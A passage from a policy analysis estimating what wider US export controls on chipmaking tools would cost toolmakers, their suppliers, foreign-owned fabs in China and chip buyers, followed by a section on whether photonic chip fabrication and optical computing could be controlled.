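| Total spending in China | $24.3 billion | $21.6 billion | $15.4 billion |
| Fabs at 22 nm and below | 61% | 35% | 51% |
| of which Chinese-owned | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Fabs above 22 nm | 39% | 65% | 49% |

The last row somewhat understates mature-node spending, since 22 nm is a mature node by the US definition. On these figures, mature-node fabs made up between two fifths and two thirds of the market. Their share has probably grown since, because the 2022 controls barred many sales to advanced fabs, and because foreign-owned plants, which accounted for much of the advanced spending in 2021, were already expected to cut back. Company accounts don't show the current split.

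Servicing revenue is easier to separate out, but only in worldwide figures. ASML reports "installed base management" sales, which ASML (2025) defines as service plus field options (upgrades to machines that customers already own). These sales came to €3.29 billion, or 28 percent of revenue, in the third quarter of 2026, based on figures in *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Applied Materials earned $1.9 billion from services in its latest quarter, or 18 percent of revenue.

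China's part of that income is hard to estimate. Chinese fabs have many DUV machines, which should bring in steady repair work, but they have no EUV machines and have stockpiled spare parts along with tools. If China's share of ASML's servicing and upgrade income matched its 20 percent share of total sales, ASML would be earning around €2.6 billion a year from that work in China, based on the latest quarter. The actual figure is probably lower. A rule that stopped only sales of new machines would leave this income in place for as long as the existing machines kept running, which is one reason toolmakers care whether the MATCH Act bans servicing or only requires a licence for it.

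### From exposed revenue to lost revenue

A simple way to estimate the cost is:

*net loss = sales in China × share controlled × share not recovered elsewhere*

The first term comes from company accounts, though 2024 was an unusually high year. The other two terms are matters of judgement, and estimates that look far apart often differ only in how they treat those two.

Rhodium's 2022 study estimated how much the October 2022 rules would cost Applied, Lam, KLA and Teradyne, an American company that makes chip-testing machines. The four were earning $16.2 billion a year in China. Rhodium assumed they would lose a share of this equal to the share of China's chipmaking capacity at 22 nm and below. The rules drew the line at 16/14 nm, but Rhodium included 22 nm because it is the last node with flat transistors. A fab at that node that wanted to upgrade would have to switch to the three-dimensional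 transistors that the rules restrict.

Chinese-owned fabs at 22 nm and below had 8.8 percent of China's capacity, which implied that the four toolmakers would lose $1.4 billion a year, or about 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Including foreign-owned fabs, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, raised the share to 32 percent and the loss to $5.2 billion, or about 10 percent of revenue.

Rhodium made a second estimate based on fabs' expected spending. SEMI forecast that Chinese-owned fabs at 22 nm and below would buy $4.6 billion of equipment in 2023. American companies' share, about 60 percent, was $2.8 billion, twice the first estimate. Including foreign-owned fabs raised the figure to $4.7 billion.

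The two low estimates differ because advanced fabs spend more on equipment for each wafer they can process. In 2022 the advanced Chinese-owned fabs had 8.8 percent of capacity but accounted for 24 percent of spending, because they were expanding faster and their tools cost more. Scaling by capacity therefore understates the cost of controls on advanced fabs. It would tend to overstate the cost of controls on mature fabs, by an amount that depends on the year. Fabs above 22 nm had about 68 percent of China's capacity, but accounted for 65 percent of its expected spending in 2022 and 49 percent of the forecast for 2023.

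Neither method provides much information about the third term. Rhodium estimated gross losses. It noted that it hadn't allowed for toolmakers selling the same equipment to fabs outside China, although most toolmakers had order backlogs of more than a year.

The 2022 estimates also depended on a forecast that was far too low. SEMI expected all fabs in China to spend $15.4 billion on equipment in 2023. A year later, the five toolmakers alone sold $38 billion there, and the gap is very large even after allowing for the servicing included in that figure. The three American companies' sales in China rose by billions of dollars, although the 2022 estimates might have led readers to expect a fall. The companies might have sold even more without the controls, but purchases by fabs that the rules didn't cover, many of them mature-node fabs, more than made up for the lost sales. If controls covered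 those fabs too, their purchases could no longer offset the loss.

### How much could toolmakers sell elsewhere?

The most optimistic view is that demand would simply move to other countries. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out of growth, companies would build the fabs somewhere else after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, said of the 2022 controls that customers who chose not to invest in China would invest where they could. The Select Committee quotes both to argue that toolmakers don't need China for long-term growth. CSIS concludes that the controls shifted demand towards other countries but probably didn't change the overall path of demand.

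This is plausible for chips that buyers need and will pay for, but less convincing for capacity that exists because the Chinese government wants it. State-owned companies provided 69 percent of the five toolmakers' revenue in China in 2024. If some of the state-owned fabs would never earn a commercial return, companies elsewhere would have no reason to build replacements. Companies elsewhere would also have no reason to match China's purchases of machines as a reserve against future controls.

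The loss also depends on whether toolmakers have spare capacity. If ASML does, it could sell to both a Chinese fab and a new customer elsewhere, so a ban would cost it the whole Chinese sale even if its other sales were growing. But if ASML can't build enough machines to meet demand, refusing one to a Chinese fab lets another customer have it sooner, and the company loses little.

By that test, late 2026 is a good time for toolmakers to lose customers. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML cannot meet AI demand. ASML plans to raise its capacity for immersion DUV machines by about 30 percent in 2027, and its standard EUV capacity as well, but still expects to fall short, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). Customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028.

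Other customers may not replace all the lost Chinese sales. Those waiting for scanners may want newer models than the NXT:1980i, and ASML can't necessarily switch its factories from one to the other quickly. Shortages also end, so a toolmaker that expands in 2027 to serve AI customers might badly want its Chinese buyers back in 2030. And the shortage of lithography machines is little evidence of demand for older etching or cleaning tools, which a mature-node fab buys in quantity and an AI chipmaker may not need.

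ASML (2025) told investors that it expected lower Chinese demand to reduce its DUV business in 2026, but it still forecast total sales no lower than in 2025. It now expects 2026 sales to be about 36 percent higher than in 2025, with much of the growth coming from EUV. These figures show that ASML can prosper while its sales in China shrink, but they don't show that it sold the same scanners to other customers.

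### The affiliates rule as a test

In October 2025, Applied Materials forecast that the Affiliates Rule, which BIS had just issued, would cut its fiscal 2026 revenue by about $600 million.

Until then, a supplier could often sell to a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List if BIS hadn't listed the subsidiary too. The rule's half-ownership test ended this, and it also applied to subsidiaries of subsidiaries. If a listed parent owned half of one company, which owned half of another, the rule covered both. The Select Committee welcomed the change but doubted it would be enough, because Chinese companies can cooperate without owning each other.

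A loss of $600 million is about 2 percent of Applied's fiscal 2025 revenue and 8 percent of the $7.5 billion it earned in China in fiscal 2021. Applied's sales in China had grown by 2024, so the loss was probably a smaller share of recent sales there. In the formula, the share controlled times the share not recovered was therefore at most about 8 percent. Lawyers and exporters regarded the rule as sweeping, so this loss is modest, though it is still large for a rule that added no new type of machine to the control list.

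The forecast was never tested, because BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 after a trade truce between the United States and China. Applied's revenue rose 21 percent in fiscal 2026, to $34.45 billion, according to 金融界's *应用材料2026财年第四财季营收104.1亿美元、同比增53%，净利润27.2亿美元* (2026). If the rule had stayed in force and the forecast had been correct, revenue would have grown about 19 percent. Applied might also have found other buyers for some of the equipment the rule would have blocked, since it made the forecast before the 2026 boom reached full force. Its chief executive expects the chipmaking-systems business to grow by more than 40 percent this calendar year, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026).

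The rule could return when the suspension ends in January, so companies planning for 2027 have to treat the loss as possible, even though none of it appears in their 2026 results.

### A worked example

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what wider controls would cost the five toolmakers together. It starts from their $38 billion of sales in China in 2024, the latest year with a total for all five.

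If the controls covered only immersion DUV scanners, the share controlled would be about 17 percent. ASML sold roughly 90 of these scanners to China in 2024, worth about €5.9 billion ($6.3 billion) at an assumed average of €65 million each.

Controls on **all new 300 mm tools** would cover about 68 percent of toolmakers' revenue in China (0.75 × 0.9). New machines make up about three quarters of toolmakers' revenue, judging by ASML and Applied. The 90 percent share of new machines sold in China that are for 300 mm wafers is a guess based on what modern fabs use.

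**Everything, including servicing.** The share controlled is 100 percent.

The share not recovered is the least certain number, so the table uses two values, a quarter and three quarters.

| Scope | Sales exposed | Loss if a quarter is not recovered | Loss if three quarters is not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV only | $6.3 billion | $1.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| All new 300 mm tools | $26 billion | $6.4 billion | $19 billion |
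| Everything | $38 billion | $9.5 billion | $28.5 billion |

The losses range from under 2 percent to 29 percent of worldwide revenue, which is about $97 billion. The lower value is more plausible for immersion scanners because they are scarce. The higher value is more plausible for the wider controls, at least in the first few years, because customers elsewhere would have to absorb a huge volume of ordinary equipment at once. The loss therefore probably rises faster than the number of machines covered. Extending controls from immersion scanners to all new 300 mm tools would quadruple the exposed sales but could multiply the loss by twelve.

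Some of these estimates are probably too high. Fabs were stockpiling in 2024, and the United States has restricted more buyers since. From 2022 to 2024, four of the five toolmakers got 45 percent of their revenue in China from companies that were on US restricted lists by February 2025. The American toolmakers now need licences for many of those sales, so they have already lost some of the revenue listed as exposed in the table. The $38 billion also includes sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, many of which the MATCH Act would exempt from its countrywide rule.

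The immersion figure could be too low for a different reason. A company that can't get immersion scanners can't build a normal 28 nm line, so it wouldn't need the etching, deposition and inspection tools that would have gone with them. Applied, Lam, KLA and Tokyo Electron would lose those orders even though no rule covered their products. However, Chinese fabs may have enough scanners in storage to keep building for a while. The calculation also covers only one year, so it excludes sales that toolmakers might later lose to Chinese competitors.

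The scanners in the first row accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue in 2024. If immersion machines still make up the same share of its sales in China, they will bring in about €5 billion in 2026, or 11 to 12 percent of its revenue. A ban would then put roughly half as large a share of revenue at risk as it would have in 2024. Most of the drop comes from AI demand outside China, so the share could rise again if the AI boom ended.

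## What would lost sales do to research spending, suppliers and chip buyers?

The industry's main argument against wider controls is about research. Lost sales in China would hurt shareholders first, but the industry argues that they would also slow the next generation of tools:

1. A toolmaker has already paid to design the machines that Chinese fabs buy. About half the price is left after the cost of building one, and part of that pays for new research.
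2. When the sales stop, the toolmaker cuts its research budget.
3. Its next tools arrive later or perform worse.
4. Competitors in other countries take over the lost sales and can spend more on their own research.
5. The toolmaker then loses customers outside China too, and the cycle starts again.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that Chinese fabs are replacing American tools with Chinese and other foreign ones, which diverts revenue and research away from the United States. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report.

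Applied, Lam and KLA had $19 billion in sales in China in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Assuming they spend 13 percent of revenue on research, those sales correspond to about $2.5 billion of research a year. Whether that research would disappear depends mostly on how much the companies would cut research spending in response to lost sales.

### Does research fall when sales do?

*Decoupling Risks* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, estimates how much American chip companies would cut research spending if they lost all their sales in China. The estimate covers companies that sell chips, not those that sell chipmaking equipment. American chip companies sold about $77 billion of chips in China in 2024 and spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research. Multiplying the two gives a research cut of about $14 billion a year, from a total of $56 billion.

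So the model assumes the link and doesn't test it. It also assumes that American companies find no other buyers, and that the United States doesn't use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign competitors from taking the sales. ITIF considers its estimate cautious because it expects companies with falling revenue to spend a smaller share of that revenue on research. In a milder case, where companies lose 10 percent of their Chinese sales, the research cut is about $1 billion.

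Other models produce quite different estimates. CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that American chip companies would lose 37 percent of their revenue and 15,000 to 40,000 jobs under a full ban. ITIF estimates a smaller revenue loss, about 24 percent, but more than 80,000 lost jobs. Companies' responses to earlier controls are a more useful guide than these models.

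*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its restricted lists with unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry. The average affected supplier lost 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, and the total loss was $130 billion. Revenue, profitability and employment also fell. In the following three years, the suppliers didn't gain new customers at home or in friendly countries.

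This is good evidence that lost sales can stay lost. But the study covers every industry, and its data end around the start of the AI boom. A toolmaker with a long queue of orders is in a better position than the average supplier. Crosignani and colleagues also found no significant fall in capital spending, which they take as a sign that the controls didn't much change companies' long-term investment opportunities.

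Studies of innovation itself mostly find harm. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that American suppliers innovated less after the United States blacklisted their Chinese customers, and that the suppliers' share prices fell by an abnormal 2.9 percent. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also found a negative effect on American suppliers, according to a summary in *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026). *China US Decoupling* found that sanctions reduced patenting by American companies with Chinese collaborators. Some of the damage may therefore come from the loss of joint work, which money from other customers wouldn't replace.

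The study closest to the toolmakers' situation, Andreas Schumacher's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* for CSIS, found the opposite. It used earnings calls to identify which of the 30 companies in a leading chip-stock index the October 2022 controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after. Spending rose by 68 percent at the affected companies and by 27 percent at the others. The 2019 restrictions on Huawei made no visible difference, as spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups.

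Schumacher's result shows that companies under export controls can increase research spending a great deal when their other business is growing, but it doesn't show that controls encourage research. The 2022 rules targeted AI chips and the tools to make them, so the companies they affected were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Those companies might have spent even more without the controls. The sample is also small, and Schumacher gave every company equal weight, so a few fast-growing ones could raise the average a lot. Schumacher warns against treating the result as support for broader controls.

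Bonnet and colleagues tested the claim that competitors take over the lost sales, using monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024. After the United States tightened its rules, other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11 billion a year. EU exports rose by 139 percent and Japanese exports by 65 percent. American equipment exports showed no statistically significant change.

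The figures probably understate what American companies sold, because trade data assign each machine to the country it ships from, and the three American toolmakers have moved a lot of production to Singapore and Malaysia. CSIS's paper on allied controls found that these companies sold 3.1 times as much equipment in China in 2024 as the United States exported there, up from 1.1 times in 2016. Chinese stockpiling may also explain some of the increase in other countries' exports.

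Still, the result suggests that foreign competitors are a danger mainly when the United States imposes controls alone. If the Netherlands and Japan applied the same rules, only Chinese toolmakers, and not ASML or Tokyo Electron, could pick up the sales that Applied and Lam lost.

### A worked example

The five large toolmakers had about $97 billion of revenue in 2024. The example below takes the losses estimated earlier for wider controls and assumes that:

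- toolmakers spend 13 percent of revenue on research, or $12.6 billion;
- their operating profit is 33 percent of revenue, or $32 billion;
- each lost dollar of sales costs them 50 cents of profit, because they no longer have to build the machine.

The two profit assumptions are close to recent results. Applied had an operating margin of 32 percent and a gross margin of 50 percent in fiscal 2026 (권, 2026, *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*). *FinanceHarness* (2026), a paper on automated financial research, lists operating margins of 35 percent for Lam, 37 percent for ASML and 41 percent for KLA.

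| Controls, and revenue lost | Research cut, if in proportion | Research as a share of revenue, if protected | Operating profit, if research is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV only, $4.7 billion | $0.6 billion | 13.7% | $30 billion |
| All new 300 mm tools, $6.4 billion | $0.8 billion | 13.9% | $29 billion |
| All new 300 mm tools, $19 billion | $2.5 billion | 16% | $22–23 billion |
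| Everything, $28.5 billion | $3.7 billion | 18% | $18 billion |

If the companies cut research spending in proportion to lost sales, the larger loss from a ban on 300 mm tools would reduce it by a fifth. If they kept research spending unchanged, their operating margin would still be 29 percent, or about 26 percent in the worst case in the table. If they spent 17.7 percent of revenue on research, as chip companies do, the amount cut in the proportional case would be about a third larger.

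The five companies could therefore afford to protect their research if they paid shareholders less. Applied Materials (2025) reported revenue of $28.4 billion for fiscal 2025 and paid out $4.9 billion in share buybacks and $1.4 billion in dividends that year, according to Quartr's *Applied Materials (AMAT) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. Losing a fifth of that revenue would have lowered its profit before tax by about $2.8 billion, which it could have covered by cutting buybacks by a little more than half.

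Companies can also change their buybacks easily. Applied Materials spent $440 million on buybacks in the quarter to July 2026, about a third of its fiscal 2025 quarterly average, while its operating income reached a record (Applied Materials, 2026).

Companies fund research when they expect to sell the result, not just because they have the cash. A toolmaker that has lost China for good sells fewer machines over which to spread the cost of a new design. This probably matters little for the most advanced tools, which China already can't buy, but it matters more for new mature-node tools because China is their largest market. The most likely loss from wider controls is therefore slower improvement in the machines for older chips, with less effect on the next generation of EUV tools.

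### AI orders and the next slump

Supporters of wider controls reply that sales driven by AI will pay for the research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls the short-term loss of revenue "real but manageable" because of demand for AI chips and the fabs to make them.

The size of the boom supports this. Applied's revenue grew by $6.1 billion in fiscal 2026, ten times what it had expected to lose that year from the Affiliates Rule. The company expects demand for fab equipment to grow by more than 30 percent in 2027, according to 中财网's *AI需求强劲爆发 AMAT四季报大幅超预期* (2026). The world market was $117 billion in 2024 and is larger now, so growth of 30 percent would add at least $35 billion, more than the largest loss in the table.

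Most of this growth would happen with or without wider controls, so it doesn't cancel the loss to shareholders. But a toolmaker whose total revenue is rising has no need to cut its research budget, even if it could have earned more without them.

The House Select Committee quotes the heads of ASML and KLA saying their companies can grow without China, but both statements date from late 2022, before sales to China surged. In July 2024, according to CSIS, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told investors that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers and that its models have no separate element for China. All three executives were talking about investment or demand to investors, whom they had good reason to reassure.

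A footnote in the House Select Committee on the CCP's own report supports the industry's side. Some toolmakers told the committee that they shipped their backlog of Chinese orders to make up for weak demand elsewhere. The five companies' combined revenue rose between 2022 and 2024, but without the growth in Chinese sales it would have fallen by about 11 percent.

Chinese fabs supported toolmakers by continuing to buy equipment when other customers stopped. Wider controls would remove that support, which would hurt toolmakers most in the first slump after the AI boom. They could still maintain research spending, but they would have to fund it from much lower profits than they earn today.

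### Smaller toolmakers and parts suppliers

AI orders help some toolmakers far more than others. ASML can replace Chinese customers with buyers of EUV machines, which Nikon and Canon don't make. Those two companies depend heavily on sales of lithography machines for older chips.

Nikon sells immersion scanners as well as dry ones, so it would lose Chinese customers under every version of the MATCH Act. Canon sells only dry scanners, so a ban on immersion machines would not cover them, but the committee's 300 mm rule would cover at least those that handle wafers of that size. The MATCH Act could also apply to Canon's scanners if officials found that China had no comparable ones.

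Screen, the leading maker of cleaning tools, is less vulnerable than Nikon and Canon in one respect, because advanced fabs also need its tools and it can benefit from AI orders. But mature-node fabs in China also buy many cleaning tools, and Screen sells chipmakers far less other equipment than Tokyo Electron or Lam do. Chinese companies are relatively strong in cleaning tools, which could keep these tools off the MATCH Act's list. Screen would then still be allowed to sell them in China, but would face strong local competition.

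Smaller companies are also less able to protect their research. Crosignani and colleagues found that banks lent on tighter terms to suppliers that had lost Chinese customers. Tighter terms are a serious problem for a company that borrows to develop its next product, but a minor nuisance for one with Applied's cash flow.

Parts suppliers would lose orders even if they sell nothing to Chinese fabs. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. If these parts make up a quarter of a machine's price, a $19 billion fall in tool sales would reduce suppliers' sales by nearly $5 billion. Suppliers would also lose direct sales if the rules stopped them from supplying Chinese toolmakers, as both the committee and the MATCH Act propose.

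Zeiss, the German optics company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and about 250 of them (59 percent) went to China. By number of machines, Zeiss depends on China more than China's 36 percent share of ASML's revenue suggests. However, the optics in an EUV machine are worth far more than those in an old dry scanner, and ASML can't build EUV machines fast enough to meet demand. If ASML lost sales to China in 2026, Zeiss could probably use the freed capacity for EUV optics, at least where the same staff and equipment can do both kinds of work.

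Trumpf, another German company, makes the lasers used to produce EUV light. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, so wider controls wouldn't directly affect that business. Trumpf also makes power supplies for the plasma used in etching and deposition, and it could lose orders for these if the toolmakers that buy them lose sales.

These suppliers matter to the whole industry. ASML warns in its annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Zeiss for a long period. The proposals would not put Zeiss at that sort of risk, but a small company that makes a single important part could be hard to replace despite its low sales. A government that wanted to limit the damage to research would get more for its money by supporting such companies than by compensating the five giants.

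### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Some of the fabs in China belong to the companies that wider controls are supposed to protect. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing and Shanghai. These fabs are also large customers of American toolmakers, and including them more than tripled Rhodium's 2022 estimate of the toolmakers' losses.

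Until the end of 2025, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could bring American tools into their main Chinese fabs under standing authorisations. BIS then replaced these with annual licences. The licences let the companies keep the fabs running, but chipmakers usually plan new production lines more than a year ahead.

The MATCH Act's countrywide rule would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs. But the original U.S. House text would also require officials to send Congress a list of all "covered facilities", which would face much stricter rules. If an advanced memory plant were on that list, the exemption would help its owner much less.

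The exemption would also make the fabs harder to sell, because it would end if a Chinese company bought them. An owner who wanted to leave China would have to accept a lower price or find another foreign buyer.

Losing access to new tools would hurt memory fabs sooner than logic fabs. The House Select Committee on the CCP notes that memory makers upgrade their fabs continually, while older logic processes stay profitable for many years. TSMC could keep making 28 nm chips in Nanjing with the machines it has, if someone could service them. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an would gradually fall behind its plants in South Korea.

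Samsung and SK Hynix might still come out ahead, because the MATCH Act would make it much harder for CXMT and YMTC, their Chinese competitors in memory, to expand. Whether that outweighs the damage to Samsung and SK Hynix's own fabs in China depends largely on how freely the United States keeps licensing upgrades there.

### Carmakers and other buyers of mature chips

Mature-node fabs still have most of the world's logic-chip capacity. If Chinese fabs couldn't expand, buyers would have fewer chips to choose from. How much prices rose would depend on spare capacity elsewhere.

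A ban on new machines might have little effect at first, because existing fabs would keep running and Chinese companies could still install the tools they have stockpiled. Chip prices would rise later, when demand had caught up with capacity. A servicing ban would take effect faster, because machines eventually stop without spare parts and repairs. To protect the global supply of chips, the committee suggests in a footnote that toolmakers be allowed to continue servicing existing legacy fabs that don't pose a major security risk.

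The effect also depends on the type of chip. Many car chips are made with processes so old that a ban on immersion scanners would barely affect them. The committee's 300 mm rule would restrict some of these chips, but mostly not the simplest ones, which are often made in 200 mm fabs.

Wider controls would limit Chinese expansion and make a new mature-node fab in Europe, Japan or the United States a safer investment. CSIS reports that many companies outside China are wary of investing in legacy chips because they fear Chinese overcapacity. Existing controls have probably made this problem worse, because Chinese companies that lost access to the most advanced tools put more effort into mature chips, for which they could still buy equipment.

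Controls would help non-Chinese fabs largely by raising chip prices. A fab that can't make money when Chinese competitors sell cheaply needs either a subsidy or higher prices, and controls can't help it through higher prices without making buyers such as carmakers pay more.

The extra cost per car could be small. If a car contains $500 of mature chips and their price rises by 20 percent, the car costs $100 more to make. Running out of chips is much more expensive, because a carmaker can't sell a car with a part missing. A dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia led to shutdowns at Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, although the chips involved were cheap.

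Chip buyers might reasonably accept higher prices in return for more suppliers outside China. But the higher prices would come first, because a new fab takes years to build and to qualify to make chips for cars. During those years, wider controls could make a shortage more likely, especially if they stopped toolmakers from servicing Chinese fabs.

Carmakers could also get this protection without export controls by signing long contracts with non-Chinese fabs. A company that did so alone would pay more than competitors that kept buying Chinese chips. Wider controls would spread the cost over the whole market, including buyers who would rather take the risk.

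## What would it cost to control photonic fabrication tools?

Photonic fabs use mostly the same equipment as mature-node fabs. To keep tools from Chinese photonics companies, the United States would therefore have to either restrict many sales unrelated to photonics or find a way to identify photonic buyers. Toolmakers could lose between a few hundred million dollars and many billions a year, depending on how officials wrote the rule.

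### How a fab makes a silicon photonic chip

The fab starts with a silicon-on-insulator wafer, which for photonics typically has a film of crystalline silicon about 220 nm thick on top of about 2,000 nm of glass. Light travels more slowly in silicon than in glass, which keeps it inside a strip of silicon, much as in the core of an optical fibre. Soitec, a French company, leads the market for these wafers. Simgui makes them in Shanghai under licence from Soitec, so China has a domestic supplier.

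The fab makes these strips, called waveguides, with ordinary lithography and etching, which remove the silicon on either side. It then turns some stretches of waveguide into modulators, which write an electrical signal onto a beam of light. In a common design, a voltage changes the number of electrons in the light's path, which slightly changes the light's speed. When this light rejoins light from an unaltered path, the two reinforce or cancel each other, so the output gets brighter or dimmer.

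Silicon is transparent to light of 1,550 nm, a standard wavelength for fibre links, so it guides the light well but can't usefully detect it. Fabs therefore add patches of germanium, which absorbs the light and produces a current. Germanium atoms sit about 4 percent further apart than silicon atoms, so germanium grown on silicon tends to form defects. Fabs limit these by growing a thin first layer at low temperature. The deposition machines that grow the germanium also make parts of ordinary transistors.

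The laser is harder, because silicon barely emits light. Manufacturers usually make lasers from indium phosphide, which they grow on separate, smaller wafers in special reactors. They bond the indium phosphide to the silicon chip or mount a finished laser next to it. In some designs, the laser stays outside the package and a fibre brings in the light. In each case, specialised assembly machines have to align the parts to within a micrometre or less.

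### Why old tools are enough

Silicon slows 1,550 nm light by a factor of about 3.48, which shortens its wavelength:

*1,550 nm / 3.48 ≈ 445 nm*

A standard waveguide is 450 to 500 nm wide. In a much narrower one, light would spread into the surrounding glass and leak out at bends. Waveguides therefore can't be shrunk like transistors, which generally improve as they get smaller, so a 5 nm process offers little benefit here.

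The finest features on a photonic chip are usually gaps of 100 to 200 nm between neighbouring waveguides. A dry DUV scanner can easily print these, since it can print lines of about 52 nm. Some photonic fabs still use immersion scanners because they produce smoother and more uniform edges. Rough edges scatter light, and a 1 nm error in the width of a ring-shaped filter shifts the wavelength it selects by roughly 1 nm, enough to select the wrong channel in some links. A ban on immersion scanners would probably make Chinese photonic chips somewhat worse but would not stop their production.

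Photonic chips also need electronics to drive them, and those electronics do benefit from finer nodes. The signal-processing chips in the fastest optical modules are made on 5 nm and 3 nm lines.

### Optical links are already a large business

Optical transceivers are plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Some data centres need millions of them to connect servers and switches, according to *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The fastest models on sale carry 800 gigabits or 1.6 terabits a second. Many contain silicon photonic chips, though others use different materials.

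Manufacturers are moving the optics closer to the processor so that signals travel through less copper. Nvidia already has a switch with the optics inside the chip's package. Lightmatter, an American company, goes further and puts a photonic layer underneath the chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives this system a total capacity of 114 terabits a second and classes it as an "early product". According to Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next*, the company showed four racks of production hardware in 2025.

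Optical links could help China get around export controls sooner than optical computing could. CSIS's *Controlling Light* explains that when moving data is the bottleneck, older chips with optical links can outperform newer chips without them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, launched in 2025, takes a similar approach. By SemiAnalysis's count, it connects 384 AI chips with 6,912 optical transceivers and has well over one and a half times the computing power of Nvidia's best rack at the time, while using about four times as much electricity. But Huawei's processors are still made on a 7 nm line, so optical links reduce the need for the most advanced chips without removing it.

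### Computing with light is still mostly research

An optical processor multiplies numbers by dimming light. If the brightness of a beam represents one number, and a modulator lets through a fraction that represents another, the light that comes out represents their product. A detector that collects several beams adds the products together. AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying lists of numbers by grids of numbers, which consists entirely of these multiplications and additions.

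Lightelligence and Lightmatter each published measured results for their processors in *Nature* in April 2025. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightelligence's processor, PACE. Lightmatter described its processor in a separate paper and in *A New Kind of Computer*. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compares the two, though all five authors work for Lightelligence.

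| | Lightelligence's PACE | Lightmatter's processor |
|---|---|---|
| Optical grids | One, 64 × 64 | Four, 128 × 128 |
| Photonic components | More than 16,000 | About 1 million |
| Control electronics | 28 nm | 12 nm |
| Speed | Up to 1 GHz, 3 nanoseconds per multiplication | 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second |
| Power | – | 78 W electrical, 1.6 W optical |
| Demonstrated on | Ising problems, a class of optimisation puzzle | Image recognition, a language model (BERT), Atari games |

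PACE solved its optimisation puzzles about a hundred times faster than commercial GPUs. These puzzles suit it because each step depends on the last, so a short delay matters more than the amount of arithmetic done per second. At 1 GHz a 64 × 64 grid performs only about 8 trillion operations a second, against 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020.

Lightmatter's processor is a better test for AI. It ran standard models with nearly the accuracy of a digital chip, and Liu and colleagues report that it reached 97.8 percent of the digital result on one image task. It performs about 0.8 trillion operations a second per watt, roughly the same as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, manages nearly three times as much, and Nvidia's power figures include memory. According to Physics World, each of the four optical cores measures 14 × 24.96 mm, so together they are larger than an A100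 but do about a fifth as much 16-bit arithmetic.

These were first-generation machines, and later designs could do much better. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) simulated three kinds of optical processor, including the converters, memory and lasers that many earlier estimates left out. In the simulations, the best one used less energy per operation than a B200. Zhu helped design that processor, and the group also wrote the simulator, so an independent test on real hardware would be stronger evidence.

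The same simulations show why progress is slow. An optical processor needs electronic converters to turn digital numbers into signals for the modulators and to read the results back. In the model, a converter's power is

*P = F × 2ᵇ × f*

where *F* measures the quality of the converter, *b* is the number of bits and *f* is how many conversions it makes each second. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies the power by 16.

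Attention, the step in which a language model compares each word with the others, is another difficulty for optical chips. It multiplies two sets of numbers that both change as the model runs, while many optical designs work best when one set stays fixed. For a 12 × 12 grid of the type researchers have studied longest, calculating the new settings alone takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. A 5 GHz optical core could have done 7.5 million multiplications in that time.

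Some 2026 work therefore aims for low latency. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* presents this as the chip's main strength, but the experiment still relied on a laser source and amplifiers outside the chip. Lightmatter says it is now "fully committed" to linking chips, and describes its processor as a preview of what may come later.

Investors have made a similar judgement. Cheng (2026) reported in *Deal Analysis* that Lightelligence raised HK$2.5 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026. In July Zhongji Innolight, the largest maker of optical transceivers, sought to raise up to HK$55 billion there, according to China Money Network's *Chinese Optical Parts Maker Zhongji Innolight Seeks Record IPO in Hong Kong* (2026).

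### The 2024 letter to Commerce

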